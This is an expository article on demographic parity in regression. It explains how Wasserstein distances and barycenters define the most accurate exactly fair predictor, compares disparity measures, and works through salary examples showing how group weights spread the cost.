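# Wasserstein Fairness Constraints in Regression and Classification, and Their Minimax Rates

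## Demographic parity and the Wasserstein distance between groups' predictions

Demographic parity, one of the best-known criteria in algorithmic fairness, requires a predictor's outputs to have the same distribution in every group, such as each sex or race. Few predictors satisfy it exactly, so it is useful to measure how far they fall short. The Wasserstein distance measures this gap in the units of the prediction itself. It is the least distance, on average, that one group's predictions would have to move to match the distribution of another's. The distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible. Since 2020, statisticians have used it to find the most accurate fair prediction of a numerical outcome (a regression problem) and to establish how well any method could learn that prediction from data.

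### The prediction setting

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) uses salary prediction as its running example. Each past record contains an applicant's features x (skills, experience), group s (one of K categories) and outcome Y (salary). The regression function f*(x, s) is the average outcome among people with features x in group s. No other function of x and s has a smaller average squared error, so f* is the best prediction if fairness is ignored. In the example, f* is the current market salary.

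Individual outcomes scatter around f* with noise that averages zero. That noise adds the same amount to the squared error of every predictor, so one can drop it and judge a predictor f by its distance from f* alone. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, define the risk accordingly:

R(f) = Σ_s w_s · E[(f(X, S) − f*(X, S))² | S = s]

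Here E[· | S = s] is the average over group s, and the weights w_s sum to one. A natural choice for w_s is the group's share of the population. By construction, R(f*) = 0.

A model with zero risk can still be unfair. Suppose employers have long paid women less than men with the same skills. Then f* is lower for a woman than for a man with identical features, and a model that estimates f* well reproduces the gap. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the gap, because it only brings the estimate closer to f*.

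Deleting the group column from the data does not solve the problem either, because other columns carry much of the same information. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, give redlining as an example. In the 1930s a US federal agency graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities and outlined in red those supposedly riskiest for mortgage lending. In the 1970s sociologists noticed that the red areas, where insurers did not want to offer cover, also had a high proportion of Black residents. A pricing model that includes neighbourhood but not race can therefore still charge different prices by race. For this reason, much of the work on fair regression lets the predictor use the group column to correct for group membership.

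### Equal rates, equal averages, equal distributions

Demographic parity is a fairness condition on groups, unlike definitions that require similar predictions for similar people. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy introduced it in 2009 for yes/no decisions, where it requires the same rate of yes in every group. For example, a bank that approves 60% of its male applicants must also approve 60% of its female applicants.

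The yes/no definition of demographic parity must be extended to cover numerical predictions such as salaries. A numerical predictor f satisfies demographic parity when, for every number t, the same share of each group receives a prediction of at most t. This includes the yes/no definition as a special case. If a manager later applies any cut-off to the predictions, the resulting yes/no decisions have equal rates across groups. This is useful because in many applications a person makes the final decision using the model's prediction.

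An easier condition, which Charpentier and colleagues call weak demographic parity, requires only that the groups have the same average prediction. Decisions based on such predictions can still affect the groups differently. Suppose three people in one group have predicted salaries of 30, 40 and 50 thousand, and three in another have 20, 40 and 60 thousand, so both groups average 40 thousand. An employer who interviews only people above 55 thousand sees a third of the second group and nobody from the first, and one who rejects everybody below 25 thousand turns away a third of the second group and nobody from the first.

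In the motor-insurance records that Charpentier and colleagues analyse, the probability of a claim is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. An insurer could make the average predictions equal by raising every woman's predicted probability by 5.8% and lowering every man's by 3%. Charpentier and colleagues consider this fix too simple because it ignores every other difference between the two distributions. From here on, demographic parity means the strong version, which requires the two groups' predictions to have the same distribution.

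If outcomes differ between groups, whatever the reason, then f* violates strong demographic parity, and any predictor that satisfies it must be less accurate than f*. Recent work therefore relaxes the constraint. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, let the groups' distributions differ by up to a chosen Wasserstein distance for each pair of groups. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, enforce parity only in chosen regions of the distribution, on the grounds that in many applications the concern is the extremes.

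### Moving one distribution onto another

The cumulative distribution function F and the quantile function Q each completely describe the distribution of a group's predictions. F(t) is the share of predictions that are at most t, which gives the rank of t within the group. Q(u) is the smallest t for which F(t) is at least u, which gives the prediction at rank u. If a group's predictions are 2, 4 and 6, then F(4) = 2/3, and Q(1/2) = 4 is the median.

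The Wasserstein distance goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the lowest transport cost. Here, the pile is one group's distribution and the ditch is another's. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much mass goes from each starting point x to each destination y, using the whole pile and filling the whole ditch. A plan may split the mass at a single point, which is sometimes necessary. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives the example of a single pile at 0 that must fill two equal holes at −1 and 1.

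W1 is the smallest average of |x − y| over all transport plans. W2 is the square root of the smallest average of (x − y)², so it gives long moves more weight. Both are zero only when the two distributions are identical, because any plan between different distributions must move some mass. A predictor therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly when the Wasserstein distance between the prediction distributions of every pair of groups is zero.

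Finding the best plan sounds laborious. With n predictions in each group there are n! ways to pair them, and in several dimensions the problem does call for a proper algorithm. For single numbers, sorting is enough: pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. To see why, take two predictions x < x′ in one group and two predictions y < y′ in the other. Compare the crossed pairing, x with y′ and x′ with y, with the pairing by rank. After expanding the squares, the crossed pairing costs more by

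(x − y′)² + (x′ − y)² − (x − y)² − (x′ − y′)² = 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y),

and the right-hand side is positive. So whenever a plan contains a crossing, undoing it saves money, and the only plan without crossings is the one that matches equal ranks. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves this for every strictly convex cost, meaning any cost that grows faster and faster with distance.

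For W1 the rank matching is still optimal, but other matchings can be optimal too. Peyré's illustration amounts to shifting books along a shelf. To turn books at positions 1 and 2 into books at positions 2 and 3, one can move both by one place, or move the first by two places and leave the second where it is. The total distance is 2 either way. With squared distances, the first option is better because its total is 2 and the second's is 4.

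Now suppose the predictions are 2, 4 and 6 in one group and 3, 5 and 10 in the other. Matching by rank pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 10.

| Rank | First group | Second group | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest | 6 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

So W1 = 2 and W2 = √6 ≈ 2.45. The top pair accounts for two thirds of the total distance but eight ninths of the total squared distance, so W2 is much more sensitive than W1 to a gap among the highest earners.

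In this example W1 equals the difference between the averages, 6 − 4, because every prediction has to move in the same direction. When predictions have to move in different directions, W1 is larger than that difference. The salaries of 30, 40, 50 and 20, 40, 60 thousand have equal averages, but matching them in order gives differences of 10, 0 and 10 thousand, so W1 is about 6.7 thousand.

Groups rarely have the same number of members, and then there is no one-to-one pairing. Quantile functions take care of this. One compares the two groups at every rank u between 0 and 1 instead of person by person:

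W1 = ∫ |Q₁(u) − Q₂(u)| du  and  W2² = ∫ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du

Chewi and colleagues also prove that W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which makes it easy to read off a plot. For two normal distributions, the squared W2 is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Shifting one group's predictions until the averages agree removes the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

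### The barycenter

The distance between two groups' prediction distributions does not determine which distribution they should share. Moving either group's predictions onto the other's distribution would achieve parity, but one group would bear the whole adjustment. The barycenter is a compromise, defined as the distribution ν that minimizes Σ_s w_s · W2²(ν_s, ν), the weighted sum of squared W2 distances to the groups' distributions ν_s.

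In one dimension it has an explicit formula. The quantile function of the barycenter is the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions,

Q(u) = Σ_s w_s · Q_s(u).

The proof uses the integral formula above to split the total cost into a separate problem at each rank u, which is to find the number z that minimises Σ_s w_s (z − Q_s(u))². The solution is the weighted average of the Q_s(u). These averages never decrease as u grows, so together they form a valid quantile function.

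With equal weights, the barycenter of 2, 4, 6 and 3, 5, 10 is 2.5, 4.5, 8, which averages the values that people of equal rank in the two groups receive. Each group lies at a squared W2 distance of 1.5 from it, so the weighted total is also 1.5. Chzhen and Schreuder take this minimal total as their measure of unfairness, U. Pooling all six predictions gives a different distribution, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10. It could also serve as a common target, but the weighted total of squared distances to it is 3, twice as much.

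This construction tied optimal transport to fair regression. Transport had entered fairness research around 2019, mainly through classification. In 2020 Chzhen and colleagues proved that the most accurate fair prediction follows the barycenter of the groups' distributions of f*. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently reached a similar result that also covers outcomes with several components.

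### Where to intervene, and how low the error can go

A model builder can act on a disparity at three stages. Pre-processing alters the data before training, for example by moving the features of different groups closer together. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by constraining disparity or adding a penalty for it to the objective. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model.

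According to Chzhen and Schreuder, work on fair regression had until shortly before their paper consisted almost entirely of in-processing, which builds stand-ins for fairness into familiar learning methods such as random forests and ridge regression. The general-purpose estimators of Chzhen and his co-authors use post-processing. They transform any estimate of f*, using only the distribution of predictions in each group. Unlabelled records, which have features and group but no outcome such as salary, are therefore enough for this step. The most accurate prediction function under exact parity is the same whether one tries to reach it during training or afterwards.

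Minimax rates describe how close any of these methods can come to its target from n records. Given a class of possible regression functions, such as all linear ones, each learning method has a worst case, the function f* in the class for which its expected risk is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any method achieves, and the minimax rate is how fast this risk shrinks as n grows, up to constant factors. Establishing a rate takes two proofs. The upper bound shows that some method achieves at least this rate on every function in the class, and the lower bound shows that no method's worst-case risk can shrink faster.

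Linear regression with p features is the standard case. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) restates the known result that, when the features are fixed in advance, the expected excess error of ordinary least squares is at most σ²p/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Each of the p coefficients contributes an error of about σ²/n, and these errors add up. With σ² = 1, ten features and 1,000 records, the bound is 0.01. No method improves on the order p/n across all linear functions, so p/n is the minimax rate.

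Chzhen and Schreuder study a linear model in which all groups share the same p slopes but each of the K groups has its own intercept, a systematic bonus or penalty for its members. The model has p + K parameters to estimate, so the rate without a fairness constraint is σ²(p + K)/n.

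## Choosing a measure of disparity

Every common measure of disparity is zero under demographic parity. The measures differ in which unequal distributions also give zero, and in how fast they grow as the groups' predictions move apart.

### Gaps in averages and at one cut-off

Most fairness audits report either the difference between the groups' average predictions or the difference between their acceptance rates at one cut-off. Both can be zero without parity, as with the salary groups that both averaged 40 thousand. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single outlier can cause this. In their example, four of the five people in group A have a predicted probability of 0.4 and the fifth has 0.9, while all six people in group B have 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, yet four fifths of group A rank below everybody in group B. Han and colleagues also trained a neural network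 on US census employment data, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average predictions. The averages came out almost equal, but the distributions still had different shapes.

For cut-offs, their example has predictions of 0.35 and 0.55 in group A and 0.45 and 0.65 in group B. At a cut-off of 0.5, half of each group passes and the gap is zero. At 0.6, nobody in group A passes and half of group B does. (The paper prints 0.67 for this gap, but the counts give 0.5.)

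A university's cut-off changes with the number of applicants each year, and lenders often choose theirs only after the model is finished. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, all at the US lender Discover, therefore assess the whole distribution of scores.

### The worst cut-off

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between two groups' cumulative distribution functions, so it equals the acceptance-rate gap at the cut-off where that gap is largest. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of predictions. It is never smaller than KS, because the predictions above a cut-off form one such set. Each distance is zero only under parity.

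Neither KS nor total variation depends on how far apart the two groups' predictions are. Suppose group A's predictions are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.41 and group B's between 0.60 and 0.61. A cut-off of 0.5 separates the groups completely, so KS and total variation both reach their maximum of 1. Each prediction in one group would have to move by 0.2 to match the other group, so W1 and W2 are 0.2. Now suppose group B's predictions are between 0.42 and 0.43 instead. W1 and W2 drop to 0.02, while KS and total variation stay at 1.

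If the predictions are used as salaries or insurance premiums, a gap of 0.02 is much less serious than one of 0.2, so the Wasserstein distance is the better measure. But if an employer applies a cut-off of 0.415, the smaller gap is enough to exclude everyone in group A, and a W1 of 0.02 gives little indication of this.

Total variation is also uninformative when computed directly from finite samples of continuous predictions. Two such samples almost never share a value, so the distance between them is 1 even when both groups have the same underlying distribution. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, chose W1 partly because it remains informative when two samples have no values in common.

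### W1 as an average over cut-offs

Jiang and colleagues also prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the acceptance-rate gap averaged over all cut-offs. This follows because W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which one can prove by measuring that area in two ways. At rank u, the distance |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| is the length of the stretch of cut-offs t that lie between the two groups' values. W1 adds up these lengths over all ranks, so it is the area of the set of pairs (u, t) with t between Q_A(u) and Q_B(u). Now fix t instead. Since Q_s(u) ≤ t exactly when u ≤ F_s(t), the ranks that belong to t are those between F_A(t) and F_B(t). Adding up over cut-offs gives

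W1 = ∫₀¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt = ∫₀¹ |P(score > t | A) − P(score > t | B)| dt.

The cut-offs span an interval of length 1, so the integral is the average acceptance gap. In the example, where one group has predictions 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65, the gap is 0.5 for cut-offs from 0.35 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.65, and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.1, which is also the difference between the two groups' predictions at each rank.

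W1 is also the smallest share of yes/no decisions, averaged over cut-offs drawn uniformly from [0, 1], that would change if one group's scores took on the other's distribution. This is because moving a score from x to x′ changes the decision at a random cut-off with probability |x − x′|.

Miroshnikov and colleagues split W1 into two parts, one from the ranks where group A has the higher prediction and one from the ranks where group B does. The parts add up to W1, and their difference is the gap between the groups' average predictions. In the outlier example each part is 0.08, so W1 is 0.16 and the averages are equal.

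### What a cap on W1 or W2 does to the gaps

The choice between W1 and W2 affects who benefits from a fairness constraint. For two groups and squared error, Wang and colleagues work out how the most accurate predictor changes under a cap on W1, W2 or W∞, where W∞ is the largest gap between the groups' predictions at any rank. A cap on W1 reduces every gap by the same amount, or to zero if the gap is smaller than that. A cap on W2 shrinks all gaps by the same factor, and a cap on W∞ reduces only the gaps that exceed it.

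If one group has predictions 2, 4 and 6 and another has 3, 5 and 10, the gaps between predictions of the same rank are 1, 1 and 4. Capping each gap at half its original value makes them at most 0.5, 0.5 and 2.

| Constraint | Lowest rank | Middle rank | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| W1 at most 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| W2 at most 1.22 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| W∞ at most 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

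The W1 cap halves the average gap but leaves most of the disparity among the highest earners. W2 or W∞ is a better choice when the main concern is a large gap in that group.

### The unfairness measure U

With more than two groups one needs a single number for all of them. Chzhen and Schreuder provide one with U, the minimal total that defines the barycenter:

U(f) = min_ν Σ_s w_s · W2²(ν_s, ν),

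where ν_s is now the distribution of f's predictions in group s. Written with quantile functions, U(f) is the weighted variance of the groups' predictions at each rank, averaged over ranks. It is zero exactly when f satisfies demographic parity. Their main reason for preferring it to KS and total variation is that it fits together exactly with squared-error risk.

For two groups, the formula reduces to U = w_A · w_B · W2²(ν_A, ν_B). A constant gap of 0.2 gives U = 0.01 when the weights are equal, but only about 0.0004 when one group has a weight of 1%, so U can be tiny even when a small minority faces a large gap. The definition allows any weights, so a model builder can give small groups more weight, but this also changes the risk, which uses the same weights.

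Multiplying every prediction by a positive number c multiplies W1 and W2 by c and U by c². KS and total variation do not change, because the same people are above a cut-off of ct on the new scale as were above t on the old one.

| Measure | Zero only under parity? | Bands 0.2 apart | Bands 0.02 apart | Predictions times c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | No | 0.2 | 0.02 | Times c |
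| Acceptance gap at 0.5 | No | 1 | 0 | Can rise or fall |
| KS | Yes | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Total variation | Yes | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| W1 and W2 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.02 | Times c |
| U, equal weights | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Times c² |

Switching from thousands of euros to euros multiplies U by a million, so a value of U means little on its own. Comparing U(f) with U(f*) in the same units solves this problem.

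Miroshnikov and colleagues require a measure to be sensitive to scale, because a measure of income inequality should reflect how far apart the incomes are. In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023), Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, of the German credit bureau SCHUFA, want a measure for credit scores that does not depend on scale. A logistic model can report a probability or its log-odds. Lenders would adapt to either and treat applicants the same way, but W1 would differ. A company could also lower W1 without changing anybody's rank by stretching the scale where the groups are close and squeezing it where they are far apart. Becker and colleagues therefore replace each score by its rank in the whole population before they calculate W1. In the example with two bands and groups of equal size, this gives 0.5 at either separation. Rank-based measures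 are suitable when scores only order people, and scale-dependent ones when predictions are amounts of money.

A small U does limit KS, though loosely. Chzhen and Schreuder add up the KS distances between each group's predictions and those of the whole population, and show that this total, U_KS, satisfies

U_KS(f) ≤ max_s(1/w_s) · √(8C̄) · U(f)^(1/4).

The bound requires each group's predictions to have a density of at most some constant C_s, and C̄ is the weighted average of these constants. Without that condition, the two bands could become narrower and closer together, so that U approached zero while a cut-off between them still separated the groups completely. The bound is proportional to the fourth root of U, so halving it requires dividing U by 16. For two equally weighted groups with densities of at most 2, the bound is 8 · U^(1/4), which falls below 0.1 only once W2 is about 0.0003.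 If the worst cut-off matters, it is better to measure KS directly.

### Parity in part of the range

Matching whole distributions can sacrifice too much accuracy when the concern is only a few points on the scale. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, note that employers report gaps at the median and quartiles under EU and UK pay-reporting rules, and that US lending auditors compare approval rates at the cut-offs lenders use. They propose choosing a few pairs of a score z and a share ℓ, and requiring that exactly a share ℓ of every group has a prediction of at most z. For example, a quarter of each group might need predictions of at most 30 thousand, and half at most 40 thousand. Variants use the population's own shares as targets or apply the requirement over a whole interval.

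Proponents of quantile constraints argue that outliers can distort transport methods, which may also behave poorly when one group is much smaller than another. Quantile constraints also still hold after any increasing rescaling of the scores. In their simulations, and on crime data from 1,994 US communities, constraining the three quartiles typically distorted the predictions less than matching the full distributions did. The loss of accuracy can grow when a rule forces one group to meet another group's quartiles.

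Le Nhat and colleagues instead require parity only above a threshold, with the same share of each group above it. For example, a hospital that gives extra monitoring to high-risk patients may need comparable predictions only for them. The optimal rule keeps each group's own predictions below the threshold and averages the groups' quantiles above it. For the earlier predictions 2, 4, 6 and 3, 5, 10, with a threshold of 6 and a third of each group above it, the top prediction becomes 8 in both groups and the other four don't change. The average squared change is 1.33, against 1.5 under full parity. The difference is small because most of the disparity is at the top. It is larger when more of the disparity is below the threshold, but localized parity leaves that disparity in place. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds can hide gaps outside the monitored region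 or serve as superficial compliance, and advise users to publish their choices and test alternatives.

### Whether parity is the right target

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to parity itself. First, it permits a lender to accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, so long as the percentages match. This can happen by accident when there is little training data on one group. Second, parity ignores real differences in outcomes. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan and 50 of 100 in group B. A perfect predictor would approve only those 130 people, which violates parity. To approve 65% of both groups, the lender must refuse at least 15 people in group A who would repay and lend to at least 15 in group B who would not.

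Hardt and colleagues' alternative, equalized odds, requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. For a yes/no loan decision, people who would repay must have the same approval rate in every group, and so must people who would default. A perfect predictor always satisfies this condition. Using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues calculated the profit of a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. The lender kept 80.2% of the maximum profit under equalized odds, 69.8% under parity, and 92.8% under a weaker condition that requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay.

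The main reply is that this argument assumes the recorded outcome is unbiased. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) holds that the argument has force when the link between outcome and group is unobjectionable. For salaries it often isn't, because past pay may be discriminatory. Equalized odds doesn't help here, since it compares people whose recorded outcomes already contain the bias. Hardt and colleagues accept that the target variable may be biased. *How to be fair?* (2024) makes the reply precise by supposing that the data come from a world that satisfies parity and that somebody then distorted the outcomes. An accurate model of the undistorted world then satisfies parity too, so parity no longer conflicts with accuracy. Not every dataset could have arisen that way. The paper derives which ones could, and finds the explanation improbable for one of its two example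 datasets.

*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) adds that the perfect-predictor argument has less force in regression, where even f* cannot reproduce each outcome. The best score can fail equalized odds even for yes/no outcomes. In one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and wealth differs by race. The best score is wealth, yet among people with the same outcome it averages two units higher in one group. They also construct a case in which the best score uses race directly but the joint distribution of outcome, race and scores is the same, so no measure based only on those quantities, including every Wasserstein distance above, can distinguish the two cases.

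Becker and colleagues point out that parity, equalized odds and calibration (the same score implies the same outcome rate in every group) are pairwise incompatible except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal outcome rates. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) concludes that choosing parity requires moral reasons. Those reasons are easier to find when the outcome is a human judgement, such as a salary, than when it is an event, such as a default. A lender who prefers equalized odds can still use the transport distance, because Becker and colleagues show that the threshold identity for W1 also holds when one compares the groups separately among people who repaid and among people who defaulted.

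## Finding the most accurate prediction under exact parity

Many predictors satisfy demographic parity, including one that predicts the same salary for everyone and one that draws salaries at random. The exactly fair optimum f0* is the predictor satisfying parity that is closest to f*. Chzhen and colleagues give an explicit formula for it, as do Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*.

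Let ν_s be the distribution of f* in group s, with cumulative distribution function F_s and quantile function Q_s. The theorem has two parts. The least risk that any predictor can have under exact parity is

min R(f) = U(f*),

and the predictor that attains it is

f0*(x, s) = Σ_t w_t · Q_t(F_s(f*(x, s))), where t runs over all K groups.

To apply the formula to an applicant, we find the applicant's rank within their own group, look up the market salary at that rank in every group, and take the weighted average. Applicants with the same rank in their respective groups therefore get the same salary. Because the least risk equals U(f*), we can use f* alone to calculate how much accuracy is lost under parity, before building any fair model.

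Chzhen and colleagues used the groups' population shares as the weights. The version in Chzhen and Schreuder allows any weights.

### Proof

Take any predictor f that satisfies parity, and let ν be the distribution of its predictions, which is the same in every group. Each person in group s has two numbers, f*(x, s) and f(x, s). Pairing them up gives a way of moving ν_s onto ν, so it is a transport plan. W2² is the smallest average squared distance of any such plan, so

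E[(f(X, S) − f*(X, S))² | S = s] ≥ W2²(ν_s, ν).

Multiplying by w_s and adding up over the groups gives

R(f) ≥ Σ_s w_s · W2²(ν_s, ν) ≥ U(f*).

The last step holds because U(f*) is the minimum of that sum over all ν, so no fair predictor has a risk below U(f*).

It remains to find a fair predictor that reaches this bound. Let r = F_s(f*(x, s)) be a person's rank. If f* has a density in each group, nobody ties with anybody else, and r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group. Now predict Q(r), where Q(u) = Σ_s w_s · Q_s(u) is the quantile function of the barycenter. Since r has the same distribution in every group, Q(r) does too, which is parity. And since f*(x, s) = Q_s(r), the average squared error in group s is

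∫ (Q_s(u) − Q(u))² du,

which is the squared W2 distance from ν_s to the barycenter. The weighted sum of these is U(f*), so the bound is attained.

Only the second half of the proof uses the density assumption. Le Gouic and colleagues state the lower bound without it, and Chzhen and Schreuder need only that the variances are finite and that no positive fraction of a group shares the same value of f*.

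When people in a group share the same value of f*, a fixed rule based on f* and the group may not reach the optimum. Suppose f* is 30 for everybody in group 1, while half of group 2 has 40 and the other half has 50. With equal weights, U(f*) = 62.5. To reach it, half of group 1 must get 35, the average of 30 and 40, and the other half must get 40, the average of 30 and 50. But a fixed rule has to give all of group 1 the same number, and under parity group 2 must then get that number too. The best choice is 37.5, with a risk of 68.75. Le Gouic and colleagues solve this by drawing at random among the matched values, so each person in group 1 gets 35 or 40 with equal probability. This restores the optimum, though an employer might find it awkward to explain to applicants that their predictions were partly random.

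The same proof works for any fairness rule that depends only on each group's distribution of predictions, which includes relaxed forms of parity.

### A salary example

Suppose market salaries f* are uniform between 20 and 40 thousand in group 1 and between 30 and 60 thousand in group 2. The quantile functions are Q₁(u) = 20 + 20u and Q₂(u) = 30 + 30u. With equal weights, their average is 25 + 25u, so fair salaries are uniform between 25 and 50 thousand in both groups. The medians, 30 and 45 thousand, both become 37.5 thousand.

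The gap between the groups at rank u is 10 + 10u, so

U(f*) = 0.5 · 0.5 · ∫ (10 + 10u)² du = 0.25 · 233.3 ≈ 58.3.

The square root of this, about 7.6 thousand, is the typical change in a salary. In this example, everybody in group 1 gets 25% more than the market salary, and everybody in group 2 gets a sixth less.

Most of the risk comes from the difference in averages. Adding 7.5 thousand to every salary in group 1 and subtracting 7.5 thousand from every salary in group 2 would equalise the averages at a risk of 56.25. Full parity also requires matching the spreads, which raises the risk by only 4%, to 58.3.

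### Choosing the group weights

The weights determine where the common distribution lies between the groups' distributions, and so how much each group's predictions must change. Chzhen and Schreuder discuss three natural choices: weights proportional to the groups' sizes, equal weights, and weights inversely proportional to size. If group 1 makes up 20% of a company's staff and group 2 the rest, their proportional weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and their inverse weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

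| Weights | Fair salaries | Fair median | Change in group 1 | Change in group 2 | U(f*) | Average pay in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 28 to 56 | 42 | +40% | −7% | 37.3 | 42 |
| Equal | 25 to 50 | 37.5 | +25% | −17% | 58.3 | 37.5 |
| Inverse | 22 to 44 | 33 | +10% | −27% | 37.3 | 33 |

Proportional weights move the minority most of the way to the majority, and inverse weights move the majority most of the way to the minority. Whether proportional weights help the minority depends on which group earns more. Here the minority earns less, so they raise its pay by 40%, but if the better-paid group were the minority, they would cut its pay by 27%.

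U(f*) is the same for proportional and inverse weights, although the two policies affect staff very differently. Comparing values of U across weightings is not very informative because the weights are part of its definition. It is better to use the same measure for all of them, such as the squared error averaged over all employees, which is 37.3 with proportional weights, 58.3 with equal weights and 121.3 with inverse weights. Proportional weights always give the lowest average because this is the error they minimise.

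Weighting each group by its share of the population also keeps the payroll constant. Under f0* every group has the same average prediction, Σ_s w_s · μ_s, where μ_s is the average of f* in group s, so the adjustment does not change the overall average. Chzhen and Schreuder call this property average stability. They illustrate it with equal weights and correctly conclude that the salary budget does not have to grow, but with equal weights the budget stays the same only if the groups are of equal size. In the company above, average pay is 42 thousand before the adjustment, and equal weights reduce it to 37.5 thousand.

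The company's total salary stays the same, even though the total for two candidates of equal rank, one from each group, can rise. Chzhen and colleagues show that with proportional weights, the pair's total rises whenever the majority candidate has the higher market salary. At the median in the example, it rises from 75 thousand to 84 thousand. But the company has four employees from group 2 for each one from group 1, and on average the one gains 12 thousand while the four lose 3 thousand each.

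### Errors other than squared error

The weighted average of quantiles comes from using squared error as the loss. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to other losses. The best fair predictor still converts each person's f* to a rank within their group and then applies one quantile function Q to everybody, but Q depends on the loss. At each rank u, Q(u) is the single prediction with the smallest expected loss over the people at that rank in all groups.

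For yes/no outcomes with cross-entropy, the usual loss for probability forecasts, Q is the same weighted average as before, so an insurer predicting the probability of a claim can use the same formula. With absolute error, Q(u) is instead a median of the groups' combined outcomes at that rank, and in general it has no explicit formula. When outcomes have very little noise, this median is close to the majority's own value. At the middle rank in the salary example, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the fair salary is then about 45 thousand instead of the weighted average of 42 thousand, so almost all of the adjustment is to the minority's predictions.

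The extension needs stronger assumptions than the original theorem. The whole distribution of the outcome, not just its average, must depend on the features and group only through the number f*. The loss must also make it optimal to pair higher values of f* with higher predictions.

### Order within groups and between them

F_s and Q never decrease, so f0* never reverses the order of two people in the same group. If one applicant has a higher market salary than another in that group, their fair salary is at least as high as the other's. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that this also holds for the best predictors under partial parity.

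Exact parity can reverse the order of two people from different groups. With equal weights, a member of group 1 with a market salary of 35 thousand gets a prediction of 43.75 thousand, while a member of group 2 with a market salary of 45 thousand gets 37.5 thousand. If the market underpays group 1, this reversal is intended.

But the same salary distributions could arise in a market that doesn't discriminate, where pay depends only on experience and group 2 has more of it. Two people with the same experience would then have the same market salary, say 35 thousand. The formula would give 43.75 thousand to the one in group 1, who is at rank 0.75, and about 29.2 thousand to the one in group 2, who is at rank 1/6. It makes the same adjustment whether or not the market discriminates, because it uses only the distributions of f*, which are identical in both cases.

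### Who bears the cost

Let a group's error be the root mean squared difference between its predictions and outcomes. For two groups, Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves that if a predictor satisfies parity, the groups' errors add up to at least the W2 distance between their outcome distributions. Under parity, both groups have the same distribution of predictions, so by the triangle inequality, the distance between the outcome distributions is at most the sum of their distances to this common distribution. Each of these distances is at most that group's error, because pairing people's outcomes with their predictions is a transport plan.

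The same argument works with W1 and mean absolute error. Since W1 is at least the difference in averages, two groups whose average outcomes differ by 15 thousand must have mean absolute errors that add up to at least 15 thousand, so at least one group has an error of 7.5 thousand or more. This is true even if an unconstrained model could predict every outcome perfectly.

Measuring errors from f* leaves noise out of the salary example. The W2 distance between the groups is 15.3 thousand. The exactly fair optimum attains the bound for any weights, which only determine how the total error is split between the groups.

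| Weights | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (0.2, 0.8) | 12.2 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| Equal | 7.6 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Inverse (0.8, 0.2) | 3.1 | 12.2 | 15.3 |

Zhao warns that the overall error can hide this. If group 1 were 1% of the staff, its error with proportional weights would be 15.1 thousand, but the error over the whole company would be only 1.5 thousand. Zhao recommends reporting the plain average of the two groups' errors instead. This average counts both groups equally regardless of size, but it doesn't help choose the weights, because it is 7.6 thousand in every row of the table. The average of the groups' mean squared errors does differ between rows. It is 58.3 for equal weights and 79.3 for the other two.

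Whether an error harms anybody depends on what the prediction is for. In the salary example, the 12.2 thousand error in group 1 is a pay rise. If a hospital predicts the risk of a disease, predicting too high or too low can do harm. Exact parity would lower the predictions for the group that is more often ill, and some of its members could miss treatment they need.

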